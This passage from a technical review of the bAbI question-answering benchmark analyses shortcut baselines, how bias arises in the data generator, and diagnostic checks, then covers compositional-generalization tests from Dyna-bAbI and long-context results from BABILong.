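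| 12 | 100 | 15 | 74 | 76.4 |
| 13 | 94 | 18 | 94 | 94.4 |
| 14 | 96 | 18 | 50 | 34.8 |
| 15 | 100 | 34 | 64 | 32.4 |
| 16 | 48 | 26 | 47 | 50.6 |
| 17 | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49.1 |
| 18 | 93 | 91 | 53 | 90.8 |
| 19 | 30 | 10 | 21 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 90.7 |
| Mean | 86.9 | 35.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 |

Kaushik and Lipton report in their abstract that passage-only accuracy exceeded 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks, but their printed figures show 13 tasks above 50% and Task 14 at exactly 50%. They also note that the passage-only network matched the intact one on Tasks 3, 13, 16 and 20, and that the question-only network reached 91% on Task 18. They conclude that some of the tasks are easier than one might think.

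Of the other tests, SQuAD was best at requiring both the passage and the question. The network tested on it gave exactly the right answer to 70.7% of questions with intact data, 10.9% with only the passage and 0.6% with only the question. At the other extreme, on a test that asks for a missing verb in a passage from a children's book, the question-only network scored 55.7% and the one given intact data scored 52.5%. The SQuAD figures are partly due to the answer format. A SQuAD model must mark a stretch of text, and in the question-only version the correct stretch was mixed in with other candidate answers and random words. On bAbI the network chose from a short list of words, so a blind guess had a fair chance of being right.

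### How far the conclusion holds

50% is a poor dividing line because the tasks have different guessing rates. On Task 9, the passage-only network scored 63% and the question-only network 64%, which is probably the share of the more common answer. The 53% on Task 18 is also about what guessing gives on a yes-or-no task.

Matching the intact network shows little about the data when the intact network did badly, as it did on Tasks 3, 16, 17 and 19. On Task 3 it scored 39%, while the passage-only network scored 60%. The intact network could have ignored the question and scored at least 60% too, so its training must have gone wrong. On the other three tasks it also scored below 60%, far below what later networks achieved.

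On Tasks 7, 13, 18 and 20, the intact network did well, but a baseline came within ten points of it. On eight others (1, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10, 14 and 15), the better baseline was at least 35 points behind. The gap was widest on Task 5, where the network scored 99% and the better baseline 34%. A high score on any of these eight required the network to use both the story and the question.

The paper gives no training-set size for bAbI and no number of runs, and it tests only one architecture. Its description of the input as a bag of words can't be fully accurate, because a network without word-order information could not have scored 100% on Task 4. The recurrent network in the last column provides a second architecture for comparison. Although it had the complete data, it scored within four points of the better of Kaushik and Lipton's two baselines on eleven tasks, and clearly beat it only on Tasks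 1 and 5. Finding the same plateaus with two different designs suggests that they come from the data.

The 95% pass threshold works well against these shortcuts. Task 20 is the only task that a baseline passed, though baselines came close on Task 13 (94%) and Task 18 (91%). The shortcuts distort averages and scores below the threshold more. A network that never saw the right question still averaged 62% over the suite, and a system that ignores every story can score 90% on Task 18.

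The formula for allowing for guesses can also allow for shortcuts, if *g* is the accuracy of the better baseline. A system that just passes Task 18 with 95% has covered

(95 − 91) / (100 − 91) = 44%

of the distance from the shortcut to a perfect score. The intact network's 99% on Task 5 covers 98% of the distance.

### Where the shortcuts come from

In the published generator, the object file for task 18 sets the size of the chocolate to 0.5 and that of the box of chocolates to 1, but gives no size for the suitcase, the container, the box or the treasure chest. The program presumably draws those sizes anew for each story. The chocolate is therefore always the smallest object, and the answer to "Does the chocolate fit in the box?" is "yes" in every story.

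If a question-only system gets all the questions about these two fixed objects right and guesses on the rest, an accuracy of 91% implies that they make up a share *x* of the questions, where

x + (1 − x) / 2 = 0.91, so x = 0.82.

Lee and colleagues reprint a Task 18 story in which four of the five questions mention the chocolate. The official data come from an older program than the published generator, but this story fits the same pattern.

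The questions in Task 20 come in three forms, and we can calculate how often each form contains its own answer. Each of four people is hungry, thirsty, bored or tired. Hungry and thirsty people both go to the kitchen.

- "Where will Yann go?" has the answer "kitchen" half of the time.
- "Why did Yann go to the garden?" can only have the answer "bored", and the bedroom likewise implies "tired". The kitchen leaves two possibilities, so a question-only system gets three out of four of these questions right on average.
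- "Why did Yann get the football?" can only have the answer "bored". The apple goes with hunger, the milk with thirst and the pajamas with tiredness.

There are four questions of the first form per story and four of the second. The third form occurs once for each different state among the four people, because only one person can pick up the object that goes with it. If the states are random, this averages 4 × (1 − 0.75⁴) = 2.73 questions. The expected total of 10.7 questions per story agrees with the actual average of about 10.8. A question-only system should therefore score

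(2 + 3 + 2.73) / 10.73 = 72%,

and the network scored 70%.

The passage-only network scored perfectly on Task 20 for a different reason. The question always seems to be about the last statement, so a reader can predict it from that line. After "Jason is tired" the question is where Jason will go, and after "Jason took the pajamas there" it is why he got them. The network still had to use the story, since it had to find the earlier line about Jason to determine whether he went to the kitchen out of hunger or thirst.

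A system that sees a Task 1 story but not the question does best by naming the room with the most people in it. If two people are in different rooms, this guess is right half of the time. With four people placed at random in six rooms, it is right 46% of the time on average, because two people often share a room.

Suppose that each statement is about a random person and each question about a random person who has already appeared. The expected accuracy of this strategy is then:

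| Statements before the question | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy (%) | 69 | 53 | 49 | 47 | 46 | 53 |

The passage-only network also scored 53%, so it probably extracted as much from the story as is possible without the question. The 2015 LSTM was given both the story and the question and scored 50%, so it may have made little use of the question.

**Tasks 2, 7 and 8.** In the Task 2 story that Lee and colleagues reprint, the football is the only object, and all three questions are about it. In their stories for Tasks 7 and 8, all the questions are about Mary, who also does most or all of the picking up and putting down. If most stories are like these, a system can usually predict the question from the story, which would explain passage-only scores between 79% and 86%.

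In the sample story for task 13, two people walk to one room and then to another, and the question is where one of them is. The answer is the last room named. Always giving that room would probably score about 94%, since the LSTM, the recurrent network, and the intact and passage-only memory networks all scored about that.

Four networks answered only about half the questions correctly on task 16, though they scored far higher on most other tasks. They are the intact memory network and the recurrent network in the table, the larger end-to-end memory network and the 2023 model described earlier. They probably picked a color from the story without matching the kind of animal. If so, their scores don't show partial success at induction.

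### A procedure for testing a system

Five checks cover most of these possibilities. The first three measure properties of the data, so anyone who cannot train a baseline can use Kaushik and Lipton's figures instead. The last two test the finished system.

| Check | What to do | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | Find the most common answer in the training file and always give it | 18–22% on Tasks 1–5, about 50% on Tasks 6, 17 and 18 |
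| Question only | Train with each story replaced by a random one from the same task | 15–22% on the tasks where the answer is a place (1–4 and 11–14), 70% on Task 20, 91% on Task 18 |
| Passage only | Train with each question replaced by a random one from the same task | 53% on Task 1, 86% on Task 2, 94% on Task 13, 100% on Task 20 |
| Supporting facts removed | Delete the marked statements from the test stories | About 7% on Task 1, measured against the original answers |
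| Names replaced | Exchange names throughout the story, question and answer | No change beyond sampling error |

A question-only or passage-only baseline that does much better than these figures points to a mistake in the data preparation, such as earlier answers left in the input. With 1,000 test questions and an accuracy near 50%, differences of up to three points can be due to chance.

These two baselines need training, so they do not carry over directly to a prompted language model. Given a story and the wrong question, the model will answer the wrong question. Asking several questions about one story is a more useful check. For Task 1, a script can ask where each of the four people is and compute the correct answers from the statements. A model that names the last room mentioned, or the room with the most people, will give the same answer for everybody.

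Deleting the supporting fact should change the answer of a system that reads the story. In the Task 1 story that thomlake prints, Daniel goes back to the hallway on line 4 and travels to the office on line 11, and line 12 asks where he is. Without line 11, the right answer is "hallway". A person in the simulation cannot move to the room they are already in, so the earlier room always differs from the official answer. If the person has no earlier move, the system can only guess. Under the same assumptions as above, this happens in a little under half of the questions, so a system that reads the story well would score about 7% against the official answers, below the guessing rate of 17%.

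Deleting lines can change the correct answer, so it is best to recompute it and score the system against the new answer too. In Lee and colleagues' Task 2 story, Mary takes the football to the garden, drops it there and goes to the kitchen. Deleting the two marked lines, her move to the garden and the drop, leaves her holding the football in the kitchen. A system that answers "kitchen" has followed the new story. If the shortened story no longer contains an answer, a prompted model may say so, and the script should count such replies separately.

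Deleting the marked facts does not work on every task, because they are not always the only evidence. In Lee and colleagues' Task 18 story, line 8 asks whether the box fits in the container. The marked facts are lines 1 and 4, which lead to the answer by way of the suitcase. But line 2 states directly that the container fits inside the box, so the question can still be answered without the marked lines.

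The opposite test removes the distractors and keeps only the supporting facts. Some loading scripts have an option for this. If a language model's accuracy on Task 3 rises from 40% to nearly 100% when only the three supporting facts remain, the model can combine them but has trouble finding them among fifty other statements. If accuracy stays low, the model has trouble combining the facts.

Another check is to replace the names in the story and the question. A network trained from scratch has no learned vector for a new name like "Priya", so it would fail for a reason unrelated to reasoning. For such a network, the test should swap names it already has, such as Mary and John, everywhere in the story and the question. The generator could have produced the resulting story, so accuracy should stay the same. A clear drop would suggest that the system had memorized test items. A pretrained model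 can be tested with completely new names. The shuffled files on Hugging Face give a less precise test, because they scramble every word at once and a drop could come from anything in the sentence.

Swapping "box" and "chocolate" throughout Lee and colleagues' Task 18 story tests whether a system relies on the chocolate being small. The chocolate becomes the largest object, and the first question becomes "Does the box fit in the chocolate?", but the correct answers to all five questions stay the same. A system that uses the shortcut will get all five wrong, while one that follows the story will not be affected. The test also works on pretrained models, which have learned from ordinary text that chocolates are small.

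### Attention and the marked supporting facts

All these checks use only the system's answers. Lee and colleagues complained in 2015 that the networks of the time had no readable intermediate stage, so nobody could tell whether a wrong answer came from misreading a sentence, storing it badly or using a network too limited for the task. Researchers can, however, inspect the internal workings of some systems.

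The bAbI data are unusually well suited to checking whether a system uses the story, because the files mark the statements it should use. In a memory network, the check is whether the statements with the largest weights are the marked ones. They are in the weights that Sukhbaatar and colleagues printed for the Task 2 story about John and the milk, but a few printed examples cannot show how often this happens. A convincing result would give the share of all test questions on which the weights match the marks, next to the share that a simple rule achieves.

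The simple rule matters because the supporting facts are often the most recent lines. In the Task 13 story, the supporting facts for each question are the two statements just before it, so a network that always looked at the last two lines would match the marks perfectly without connecting "they" to anyone. Tasks 2 and 3 are better tests of attention because the relevant lines can be far from the question. For the last question in the Task 2 story above, one of the two marked lines is seven lines back. In a story with 15 statements and two supporting facts, picking two lines at random finds both less than 1% of the time.

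A mismatch with the marked lines isn't always an error either. Line 2 directly answers the box-and-container question, but the file does not mark it. In the Task 16 story with the green lions, the marked lines are about Lily, although the lines about Bernhard are equally good evidence. A network that looked at Bernhard would appear to have used the wrong evidence.

Even where the attention weights match the marked supporting facts, they show only which statements the network drew on at one stage, not whether the answer depended on them. If removing the most heavily weighted statement changes the answer and removing a random distractor does not, the network did rely on that statement. Weights are harder to interpret in a Transformer than in a memory network. After the first layer, the vector at the word "office" already contains information from other words, so weight on that position is not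 the same as weight on the sentence about the office.

The number of processing steps is even less direct evidence. The Universal Transformer took more steps on tasks with more supporting facts, which fits the idea that it follows the chain of facts. However, task 3 also has by far the longest stories of the three location tasks, which may account for some of the increase.

### Probing for the state of the world

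Probing tests what information a network contains, whether or not that information shows up in the answer. A researcher runs the network on a story, records its internal numbers after each statement and trains a small classifier to predict something from them, such as Mary's current room. The simulation supplies an exact label for every line, as in the state table for the Task 2 story near the beginning of this report.

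A probe needs controls of its own:

- The same probe should be trained on a network with random, untrained weights. Any accuracy it reaches there comes from the input words, not from anything the network has learned.
- The probe should be tested on lines where Mary's room is not the last room named. A classifier trained on bAbI stories can pick up the last-room shortcut as easily as a network can.
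- It should also be tested on people whom the question does not mention. A network that tracks the whole story will have their locations too, while one that reads the question first may have discarded them.

A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. In Task 18, a network could record every object's size correctly and still base its answers on the word "chocolate". Researchers can get stronger evidence by replacing the internal numbers that represent the kitchen with those that represent the garden, leaving the story unchanged, and checking whether the answer changes to "garden".

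Some of Schlag and Schmidhuber's evidence is of this stronger kind. When they removed the *move* operation, the network failed Task 3, as expected from its design. The network's vectors also group by person, but this is weaker evidence, because a network can tell people apart and still use a shortcut to answer. They designed the network so that it should be able to combine a person it has learned with any relation without further training, which is a prediction about unfamiliar stories.

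### Written reasoning steps

A prompted language model can write out its reasoning, and for bAbI a script can compare what it writes with the marked facts. In the Task 2 story with Mary and the football, the chain should contain the line where she grabs the ball and the line where she goes to the office. There are four possible results:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct chain** | Consistent with reasoning from the story | The model slipped in the last step, or the script misread the answer |
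| **Wrong chain** | A shortcut, a lucky guess or a valid chain that the file does not mark | The model chose the wrong statements |

The useful cases are those where the answer is right but the chain of supporting facts is wrong, or the reverse, and accuracy alone cannot separate them from the others. On Task 6, a model with the wrong chain still has about an even chance of giving the correct "yes" or "no". On Task 1 the chance is about one in six, so a correct answer there is stronger evidence that the model used the right chain.

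The written steps may still not be what produced the answer. One test is to stop the model after its reasoning, change "office" to "garden" in the last step, and let it continue. If it answers "garden", the answer followed from the written steps. If it answers "office", it may have ignored its steps or used the story to correct the mistake. Removing the story from the input before the final answer rules out the second explanation, though it also changes the task slightly. This is easier to control in a system that selects facts and draws conclusions in separate calls, as *Selection-Inference* does, because the experimenter decides what the second call receives.

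## Testing systems on new combinations

A network can use the story properly and still have learned only the kinds of story it trained on. The official test sets cannot reveal this because the same generator, with the same settings, produces the training and test files for each task, so every pattern in the test file also occurs in training. A system that has learned these patterns one by one scores as well as one that has learned a general rule.

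In Task 11, for example, pronouns appear only in sentences about movement, such as "After that she went to the garden". The test file has no sentences like "After that she dropped the milk". Mitra and Baral's system passes the task with five separate rules, one for each verb of movement, so a system can pass the official test without understanding pronouns in general.

Handling new combinations of elements that training showed only separately is called compositional generalization. Tamari and colleagues built tests for it with Dyna-bAbI, their rewritten generator. They describe the requirement with the concept sets introduced earlier, which list the events, linguistic constructions and question types of a task. If the training tasks have the concept sets C₁ to Cₘ, the concept set of the test must satisfy

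C_test = C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₘ, and C_test ≠ Cᵢ for every i.

Every element of the test therefore occurs somewhere in training, but no single training task contains them all.

### The mixed tests

Tamari and colleagues made three mixed tests from the tasks about people and objects.

| Mixed test | Elements taken from | Average statements per story | Average supporting facts | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
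| Two-task | Tasks 2 and 11 | 13.25 | 2.05 | 1,000 |
| Seven-task | Tasks 1–3, 5 and 11–13 | 20 | 2.5 | 3,000 |
| Twelve-task | Tasks 1–3 and 5–13 | 20 | 3.7 | 6,000 |

The mixed questions also need more supporting facts than those in the original training data, which need an average of 1.68 on the seven tasks and 1.42 on the twelve. If the program combined elements purely at random, most questions would need only one or two facts, so it generates many candidates and discards some of the easy ones, a method called rejection sampling. The sentence templates and verbs are those of the original tasks, except that Tamari and colleagues removed the confusing word "there".

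One question from the twelve-task test is whether Bill is in the bathroom. The story has twenty statements, and the table shows those relevant to the marked solution.

| Line | Statement | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bill and Jeff moved to the park. | Both are in the park |
| 2 | Following that they journeyed to the bathroom. | Both are in the bathroom |
| 3 | Bill is either in the hallway or the office. | Bill has left, and Jeff is still in the bathroom |
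| 4 | Jeff picked up the apple. | The apple is in the bathroom, with Jeff |
| 5 | Following that he dropped the apple. | The apple stays in the bathroom |
| 12 | Bill is either in the kitchen or the bathroom. | Two rooms are possible |
| 15 | Bill got the apple. | Bill is where the apple is, in the bathroom |

The answer is "yes", and the marked supporting facts are lines 1, 2, 4, 5 and 15. Task 13 covers "they", Task 10 covers "either … or", and Task 2 covers picking up and dropping objects. Line 5 combines a pronoun with a drop, which no training task does. The last step also reverses the inference in Task 2, because it uses the object's location to find the holder's.

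There is a second way to reach the answer, which the file does not mark. Jeff goes to the garden on line 16 and back to the bathroom on line 17, and on line 20 Bill hands him the milk, so the two must be in the same room. This route also relies on the giver and the receiver being together, which no question in the original tasks requires.

### Results after training on the original tasks

In the first experiment, five systems trained on the 10k version of the original tasks. Two of them, the recurrent entity network and self-attentive associative memory, are networks designed for bAbI. BiDAF is a general question-answering network without pretraining, and RoBERTa and T5 are pretrained language models. The table gives accuracy in percent. BiDAF and RoBERTa answer by marking a span of text, so they could run on only some of the twelve tasks.

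| System | Two tasks, original | Two tasks, mixed | Seven tasks, original | Seven tasks, mixed | Twelve tasks, original | Twelve tasks, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent entity network | 99.0 | 72.0 | 96.8 | 22.2 | 96.2 | 32.0 |
| Self-attentive associative memory | 99.9 | 67.6 | 99.4 | 26.7 | 99.3 | 35.7 |
| BiDAF | 100 | 97.2 | 100 | 30.5 | – | – |
| RoBERTa | 100 | 98.7 | 100 | 57.7 | – | – |
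| T5 | 99.9 | 98.1 | 99.8 | 49.6 | 99.5 | 67.4 |

These figures are from the version published in 2022. The 2021 preprint by Tamari and colleagues gave T5 62.7% on the seven-task mix, and papers that cite the preprint may still repeat that number. RoBERTa's lead over T5 is also less certain than it looks, because a separate breakdown of its results by number of facts comes to about 53% overall.

The five systems score almost the same on the original tests. On the seven-task mix, the two specialized networks answered about a quarter of the questions correctly, not far above random guessing among six or more rooms, even though Tamari and colleagues used the best of ten tries for each network.

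Tamari and colleagues conclude that pretraining matters much more than a specialized architecture. Results from a larger group of models on the seven-task mix support this. Nine general networks without pretraining scored between 30.5% and 44.2%, and ten pretrained models scored between 47.6% and 80.0%. But on the two-task mix, BiDAF scored 97.2% without pretraining, far above the specialized networks. It can only answer with words from the story, which may have helped.

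These scores are not a reliable way to rank the three mixed tests by difficulty. T5 and both specialized networks did better on the twelve-task mix than on the seven-task mix, probably because the larger mix also has yes-or-no, counting and list questions. Counting and list questions are relatively easy because the stories always state when somebody picks something up or hands it over.

The models' largest single weakness was on questions that depend on one person giving something to another. These make up 567 of the 3,000 questions in the seven-task mix, and T5 answered about 13% of them correctly, RoBERTa 7% and BiDAF 4%. The original tasks never ask where the people in such an exchange are, but this omission explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Without these questions, T5 would have scored about 58% instead of about 50%.

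### More questions or more varied stories

The second experiment tested two ways to improve the training data, only on T5. One kept the original stories and added every possible question about where a person or an object is. The other used new twenty-statement stories, selected so that questions needing one, two, three or more facts were about equally common. In the new stories, pronouns, joint subjects, negations and "either … or" still appeared only with movement, so the mixed tests contained combinations that were not in the training data.

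| Training data | Questions, seven tasks | Accuracy on the seven-task mix | Questions, twelve tasks | Accuracy on the twelve-task mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63,000 | 49.6% | 108,000 | 67.4% |
| Original with added questions | 190,158 | 71.6% | 368,831 | 72.2% |
| More varied stories | 17,000 | 95.8% | 24,772 | 84.8% |

Varied stories worked better with less than a tenth as many questions. Tamari and colleagues call the gain from added questions marginal. That fits the twelve-task mix, where the gain was about five points, but the corrected T5 figure makes it 22 points on the seven-task mix. The added questions include ones about where people are in stories about giving, which the original tasks lack. The varied training data also include such questions, so part of their advantage over the original data comes from the questions rather than the variety of the stories.

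With varied training, T5 passed the 95% mark on the seven-task mix. On the twelve-task mix, its accuracy was 99.0% for questions with one supporting fact, 96.3% with two and 81.2% with three or more. These figures and the overall accuracy imply that questions with three or more facts make up nearly four fifths of the test and account for at least 94% of the errors. According to the paper's abstract, accuracy on complex combinations is below 70% even with varied data, but the detailed results give a figure that low (67.7%) for the training with added questions.

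Training on the varied data lowered T5's accuracy on the original seven tasks to 96.9%, and to 78.4% on questions with three or more facts. Tamari and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the very long stories in the original data, since the model had trained only on stories of twenty statements. A system trained to combine elements can therefore score lower on the official test than one that merely fits the official data.

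### Two forms of the same question

If a model answers "bathroom" when asked where Bill is, it should answer "yes" when asked whether he is in the bathroom. T5 often failed to do this. In the story above, it named the bathroom correctly but answered "maybe" to the yes-or-no question.

Tamari and colleagues measured how common this is for the T5 model with varied training. They rewrote all 446 questions in the twelve-task mix whose answer is "yes" as questions about where the person is.

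| | "Where is …?" correct | "Where is …?" wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **"Is … in the …?" correct** | 209 | 4 |
| **"Is … in the …?" wrong** | 145 | 88 |

The model got 79% of the questions right in the "where" form and 48% in the yes-or-no form. In 145 of the 354 cases in which it named the right room, it failed to confirm that the person was there, so the two answers did not come from a single record of where everybody is. The correct answer to every yes-or-no question in the set is "yes", so the 48% does not measure how well the model answers yes-or-no questions overall.

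The likely cause is a pattern from Task 10. In its training data, "maybe" is a typical answer when the story has placed a person in one of two rooms. The pattern goes wrong when another line settles the matter. In one mixed story, John is either in the bedroom or the kitchen, and he drops the football. Daniel is either in the school or the bedroom, and he takes the football. The two must have been in the same room, and the only room on both lists is the bedroom:

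{bedroom, kitchen} ∩ {school, bedroom} = {bedroom}.

T5 always answered "maybe" to questions of this type, such as whether John is in the bedroom, so its accuracy on them was close to zero. Guessing at random among "yes", "no" and "maybe" would have done better.

### New people in familiar tasks

Schlag and Schmidhuber had already tested a simpler kind of new combination in 2018, pairing a person's name with a task. For example, Mary might walk around in the training stories but never pick anything up, while other people do. A network that has learned a general rule for picking things up should still correctly answer what Mary is carrying in a test story.

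Schlag and Schmidhuber combined eight tasks that use the same four names (1, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12 and 13) and added five new people. Alex appeared in the training stories of all eight tasks, Glenn in six, Jordan in four, Mike in two and Logan in only one. The test covered all forty pairs of a new person and a task, 19 of which had not appeared in training. They report high accuracy on these unfamiliar pairs and better generalization than an earlier leading network. This fits the design of their network, which stores people and relations separately.

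The evidence is weaker than it sounds because only 20% of the stories made for a new person have a question that mentions that person. A network that got all of those questions wrong could still score about 80% by answering the others correctly. Average accuracy over these stories therefore understates any difficulty with the new people, and accuracy on the questions that mention them would be a better measure.

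The test with new names also leaves the events and sentences unchanged. A network that treats all names alike will pass it, even if it has never seen a pronoun combined with someone dropping an object. A network could therefore do well with new names and poorly on the mixed tests, though nobody appears to have run Schlag and Schmidhuber's network on them.

### Whether the training data are to blame

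These failures could be blamed on the training data rather than the models, and Tamari and colleagues largely take this view themselves. A network that links pronouns only to movements fits all the original training questions, so nothing in training pushes it towards the broader rule.

Their control experiment supports the reply. They took T5, already trained on the original tasks, and trained it further on a small number of mixed questions that were not in the test. Accuracy rose above 90% on both the seven-task and twelve-task mixes with 500 extra questions per question type, or about 1,500 and 3,000 questions in total, respectively, so the mixed questions are not too hard for the model to learn. But the control does not show that the model can combine elements by itself, because the mixed patterns were no longer new once it had trained on them.

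The reply is strongest for the questions about giving. Learning that the two people are in the same room never helps a model on the original data, so it would be odd to fault a model for not learning this rule of an artificial world.

The argument that the training data is to blame is weaker for the remaining questions, of which T5 still got about four in ten wrong. These questions need only facts about movement, possession and reference that the training tasks cover separately. The solver by Yang and colleagues uses a single set of hand-written rules about events for most of these tasks, so rules that carry over from one task to another do exist. The systems' results also differed widely after training on identical bAbI data, from 22% for the recurrent entity network to 80% for the largest version of ALBERT, another pretrained model. The bAbI data alone cannot explain that spread. Pretraining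 can explain part of it, but pretraining is itself training on more varied text, so training data is still partly to blame.

The results hardest to dismiss come from asking the same question in two forms. After training on varied stories, T5 answered the "where" form correctly, which shows it had the information it needed, but it still got the yes-or-no form wrong. More varied yes-or-no questions in training might remove this error, but a model that tracked the story independently of the question would not need them.

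The second experiment used only T5, so it is unknown whether the specialized networks would have learned to combine elements from the varied stories.

### Agreement with a test that people wrote

A harder test is not necessarily a better one. Tamari and colleagues therefore checked whether the mixed tests rank models in the same order as SQuAD, the set of questions about Wikipedia articles. They used the measure from *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, which first appeared in 2021 as *Can Small and Synthetic Benchmarks Drive Modeling Innovation?*

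The measure is called concurrence. Researchers train and test each method separately on both benchmarks, and the concurrence is the correlation between the two lists of scores. Pearson's *r* measures how close the relation is to a straight line. Kendall's τ compares the rankings. If *A* is the number of pairs of methods that both benchmarks put in the same order and *D* the number they put in opposite orders,

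τ = (A − D) / (A + D).

τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The paper's rough guideline is that a τ above 0.8 is high.

| Test compared with SQuAD | *r* | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Original seven tasks, lowest and highest value for a single task | −0.40 to 0.08 | −0.35 to 0.03 |
| Two-task mix | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Seven-task mix | 0.92 | 0.78 |

The 0.78 is just under the guideline, but so is the 0.77 between SQuAD and DROP, a test of human-written questions about numbers in a passage.

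On the original tasks, a method with a low SQuAD score can beat one with a high SQuAD score. The large version of SpanBERT, a pretrained model, scored 88.7% on SQuAD but only 56.6% on Task 1 after 9,000 training questions. RaSoR, an older network without pretraining, scored 100% on Task 1 despite having the lowest SQuAD score of the twenty methods, 64.9%.

Much of the agreement between the seven-task mix and SQuAD comes from the advantage of pretrained methods over the others. The comparison covers 19 methods, which form 171 pairs, and by the published scores 152 of these pairs are in the same order on both tests. In 90 pairs, only one method is pretrained, and it always wins on both tests. Among the ten pretrained methods τ is 0.64, and among the nine others it is only 0.39. The mix therefore reproduces the finding that pretraining helps, but it is a poorer guide to which of two similar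 methods is better.

Model size may account for part of the remaining agreement. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that scale predicts language models' scores so strongly that attempts to extract separate abilities from many benchmarks mostly recover the number of parameters. Among the 19 methods, the larger versions of BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT all beat the smaller ones on both SQuAD and the seven-task mix. The two tests could both favor larger models without measuring the same skill.

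A benchmark can also have high concurrence without testing story understanding. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* includes a benchmark whose passages are 150 random words and whose questions can be answered by finding similar words. Its ranking of the methods without pretraining agreed closely with SQuAD's, but its ranking of the pretrained models did not. A second artificial benchmark, with passages made from strings of facts in the Wikidata database, agreed with SQuAD for both groups, so computer-generated text does not always lead to low concurrence. bAbI has low concurrence mainly because most methods score either close to 100% or close to guessing.

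### Mixed stories and current language models

All the models in Tamari and colleagues' experiments date from 2020 or earlier, and the T5 version had 220 million parameters, so their scores don't show how well a 2026 language model would do on the mixed tests. More recently, *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* suggested that bAbI's small vocabulary may limit generalization, and expanded the tasks synthetically. But new words alone do not test new combinations of events, constructions and question types. For language models more generally, Kearns cites several studies in which rephrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem changed scores drastically.

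A mixed test also means something different for a prompted model. Nobody has trained it on the separate tasks and withheld the combinations, so it is unclear which combinations are new to it. Researchers can still measure what combining costs by generating four sets of stories with equal numbers of statements and supporting facts:

| | People only walk about | People also carry objects |
|---|---|---|
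| **Names only** | baseline | objects alone |
| **Names and pronouns** | pronouns alone | both |

If accuracy falls by three points with objects alone and by two with pronouns alone, the separate difficulties can explain a fall of about five points with both. A much larger fall suggests that the system has trouble with the combination itself. With 500 questions in each set and an accuracy of about 80%, each figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so only a large extra fall would be convincing.

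The prompt has to state the conventions of the mixed stories, which are less natural than those of the original stories. In one story, line 9 places Bill in the office and line 10 places him in the cinema, with no movement in between. The later line replaces the earlier one, but a careful reader could call the story contradictory. The prompt should also say that people must be in the same room as an object to pick it up, and in the same room as another person to hand it to them.

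Asking each question in both forms can reveal errors without an answer key. If a model answers that Bill is in the bathroom but does not answer "yes" when asked whether he is there, at least one of the two answers is wrong.

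## Hiding the stories in long texts

Tamari and colleagues made bAbI harder by changing the stories. BABILong, by Kuratov and colleagues, keeps the original stories but scatters their statements through passages from old books, so a language model has to find the statements before it can reason about them. The longest ready-made texts are 10 million tokens long, about thirteen times the length of *War and Peace*.

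### How a story gets into a book

The book text comes from PG19, a collection of Project Gutenberg books published before 1919. A program splits a book into sentences and adds them in their original order until the text reaches the required length. It inserts the story's statements at random points between these sentences, also in their original order.

One printed example combines a Task 3 story about Sandra with a passage on landscape gardening:

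| Source | Text |
|---|---|
| Book | The start of a sentence, ending in "said Mr." |
| Story | Sandra travelled to the office. |
| Book | The rest of that sentence and four more |
| Story | Sandra picked up the football there. |
| Book | Three sentences |
| Story | Sandra journeyed to the garden. |
| Book | Two sentences |
| Story | Sandra journeyed to the bathroom. |
| Book | Two sentences |

The question is where the football was before the bathroom, and the answer is "garden". The first statement interrupts a sentence because the program treated the period in "Mr." as the end of the sentence. The book's text can also overlap with the story. In the printed Task 4 example, the correct answer is "garden", and the book passage mentions a garden scene. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that such overlaps can make the test harder.

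The stated lengths are approximate because Kuratov and colleagues count tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer. Their 128K texts average 127,695 tokens for GPT-2 but 137,222 for Llama 2. A model that splits text like Llama 2 and accepts at most 128K tokens cannot fit the whole input, and a script that cuts off the excess may delete part of the story or the question.

### Language models given the whole text

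Kuratov and colleagues call an accuracy above 85% satisfactory and one below 30% a complete failure, but say these limits should be adapted to the task. The upper limit is more lenient than the 95% pass threshold for bAbI. The lower limit is about ten points above what a model would score on Tasks 1 to 5 by always giving the most common answer.

The 2024 tests covered 34 models. On Task 1, most kept their accuracy above 85% only up to about 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B did so up to 16,000 tokens, and Qwen 2.5 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 64,000. No model reached 85% on Task 2 once book text surrounded the stories, or on Task 3 even without book text. The Gemini figures exclude the requests that its safety filter refused, up to 14% of them on the longer texts.

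The best-known conclusion from these tests is that popular language models use only 10–20% of their context, the input they can take in at once. GPT-4, for example, accepts 128,000 tokens but did well on Task 1 only up to 16,000, or 12.5%. This percentage describes how long a text the model can handle well, and does not mean that it reads only the first eighth of a longer one. When Kuratov and colleagues placed all the statements in one quarter of the text, GPT-4 Turbo had the most trouble when that quarter was in the middle.

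Their main figure is the average over Tasks 1 to 5. The median accuracies on the plain stories average 67%, so a typical model of 2024 was well short of 85% even without any book text added.

The public leaderboard does not show how current models perform. The latest update that Kuratov and colleagues list, from April 2025, added models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. The group last changed the file of model answers on its Hugging Face account, RMT-team, in May 2025.

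In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) studied whether models need long inputs at all. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on 550 BABILong questions from ten tasks, with texts of 64,000 to 1 million tokens. With the text in the input, Claude answered 67.1% correctly and GPT 70.7%. In 2024, Phi-3-medium averaged 30% and Jamba 34% on Tasks 1 to 5 at 128,000 tokens. The two sets of tasks differ, but the improvement is clearly large. Both newer models still scored below 85%.

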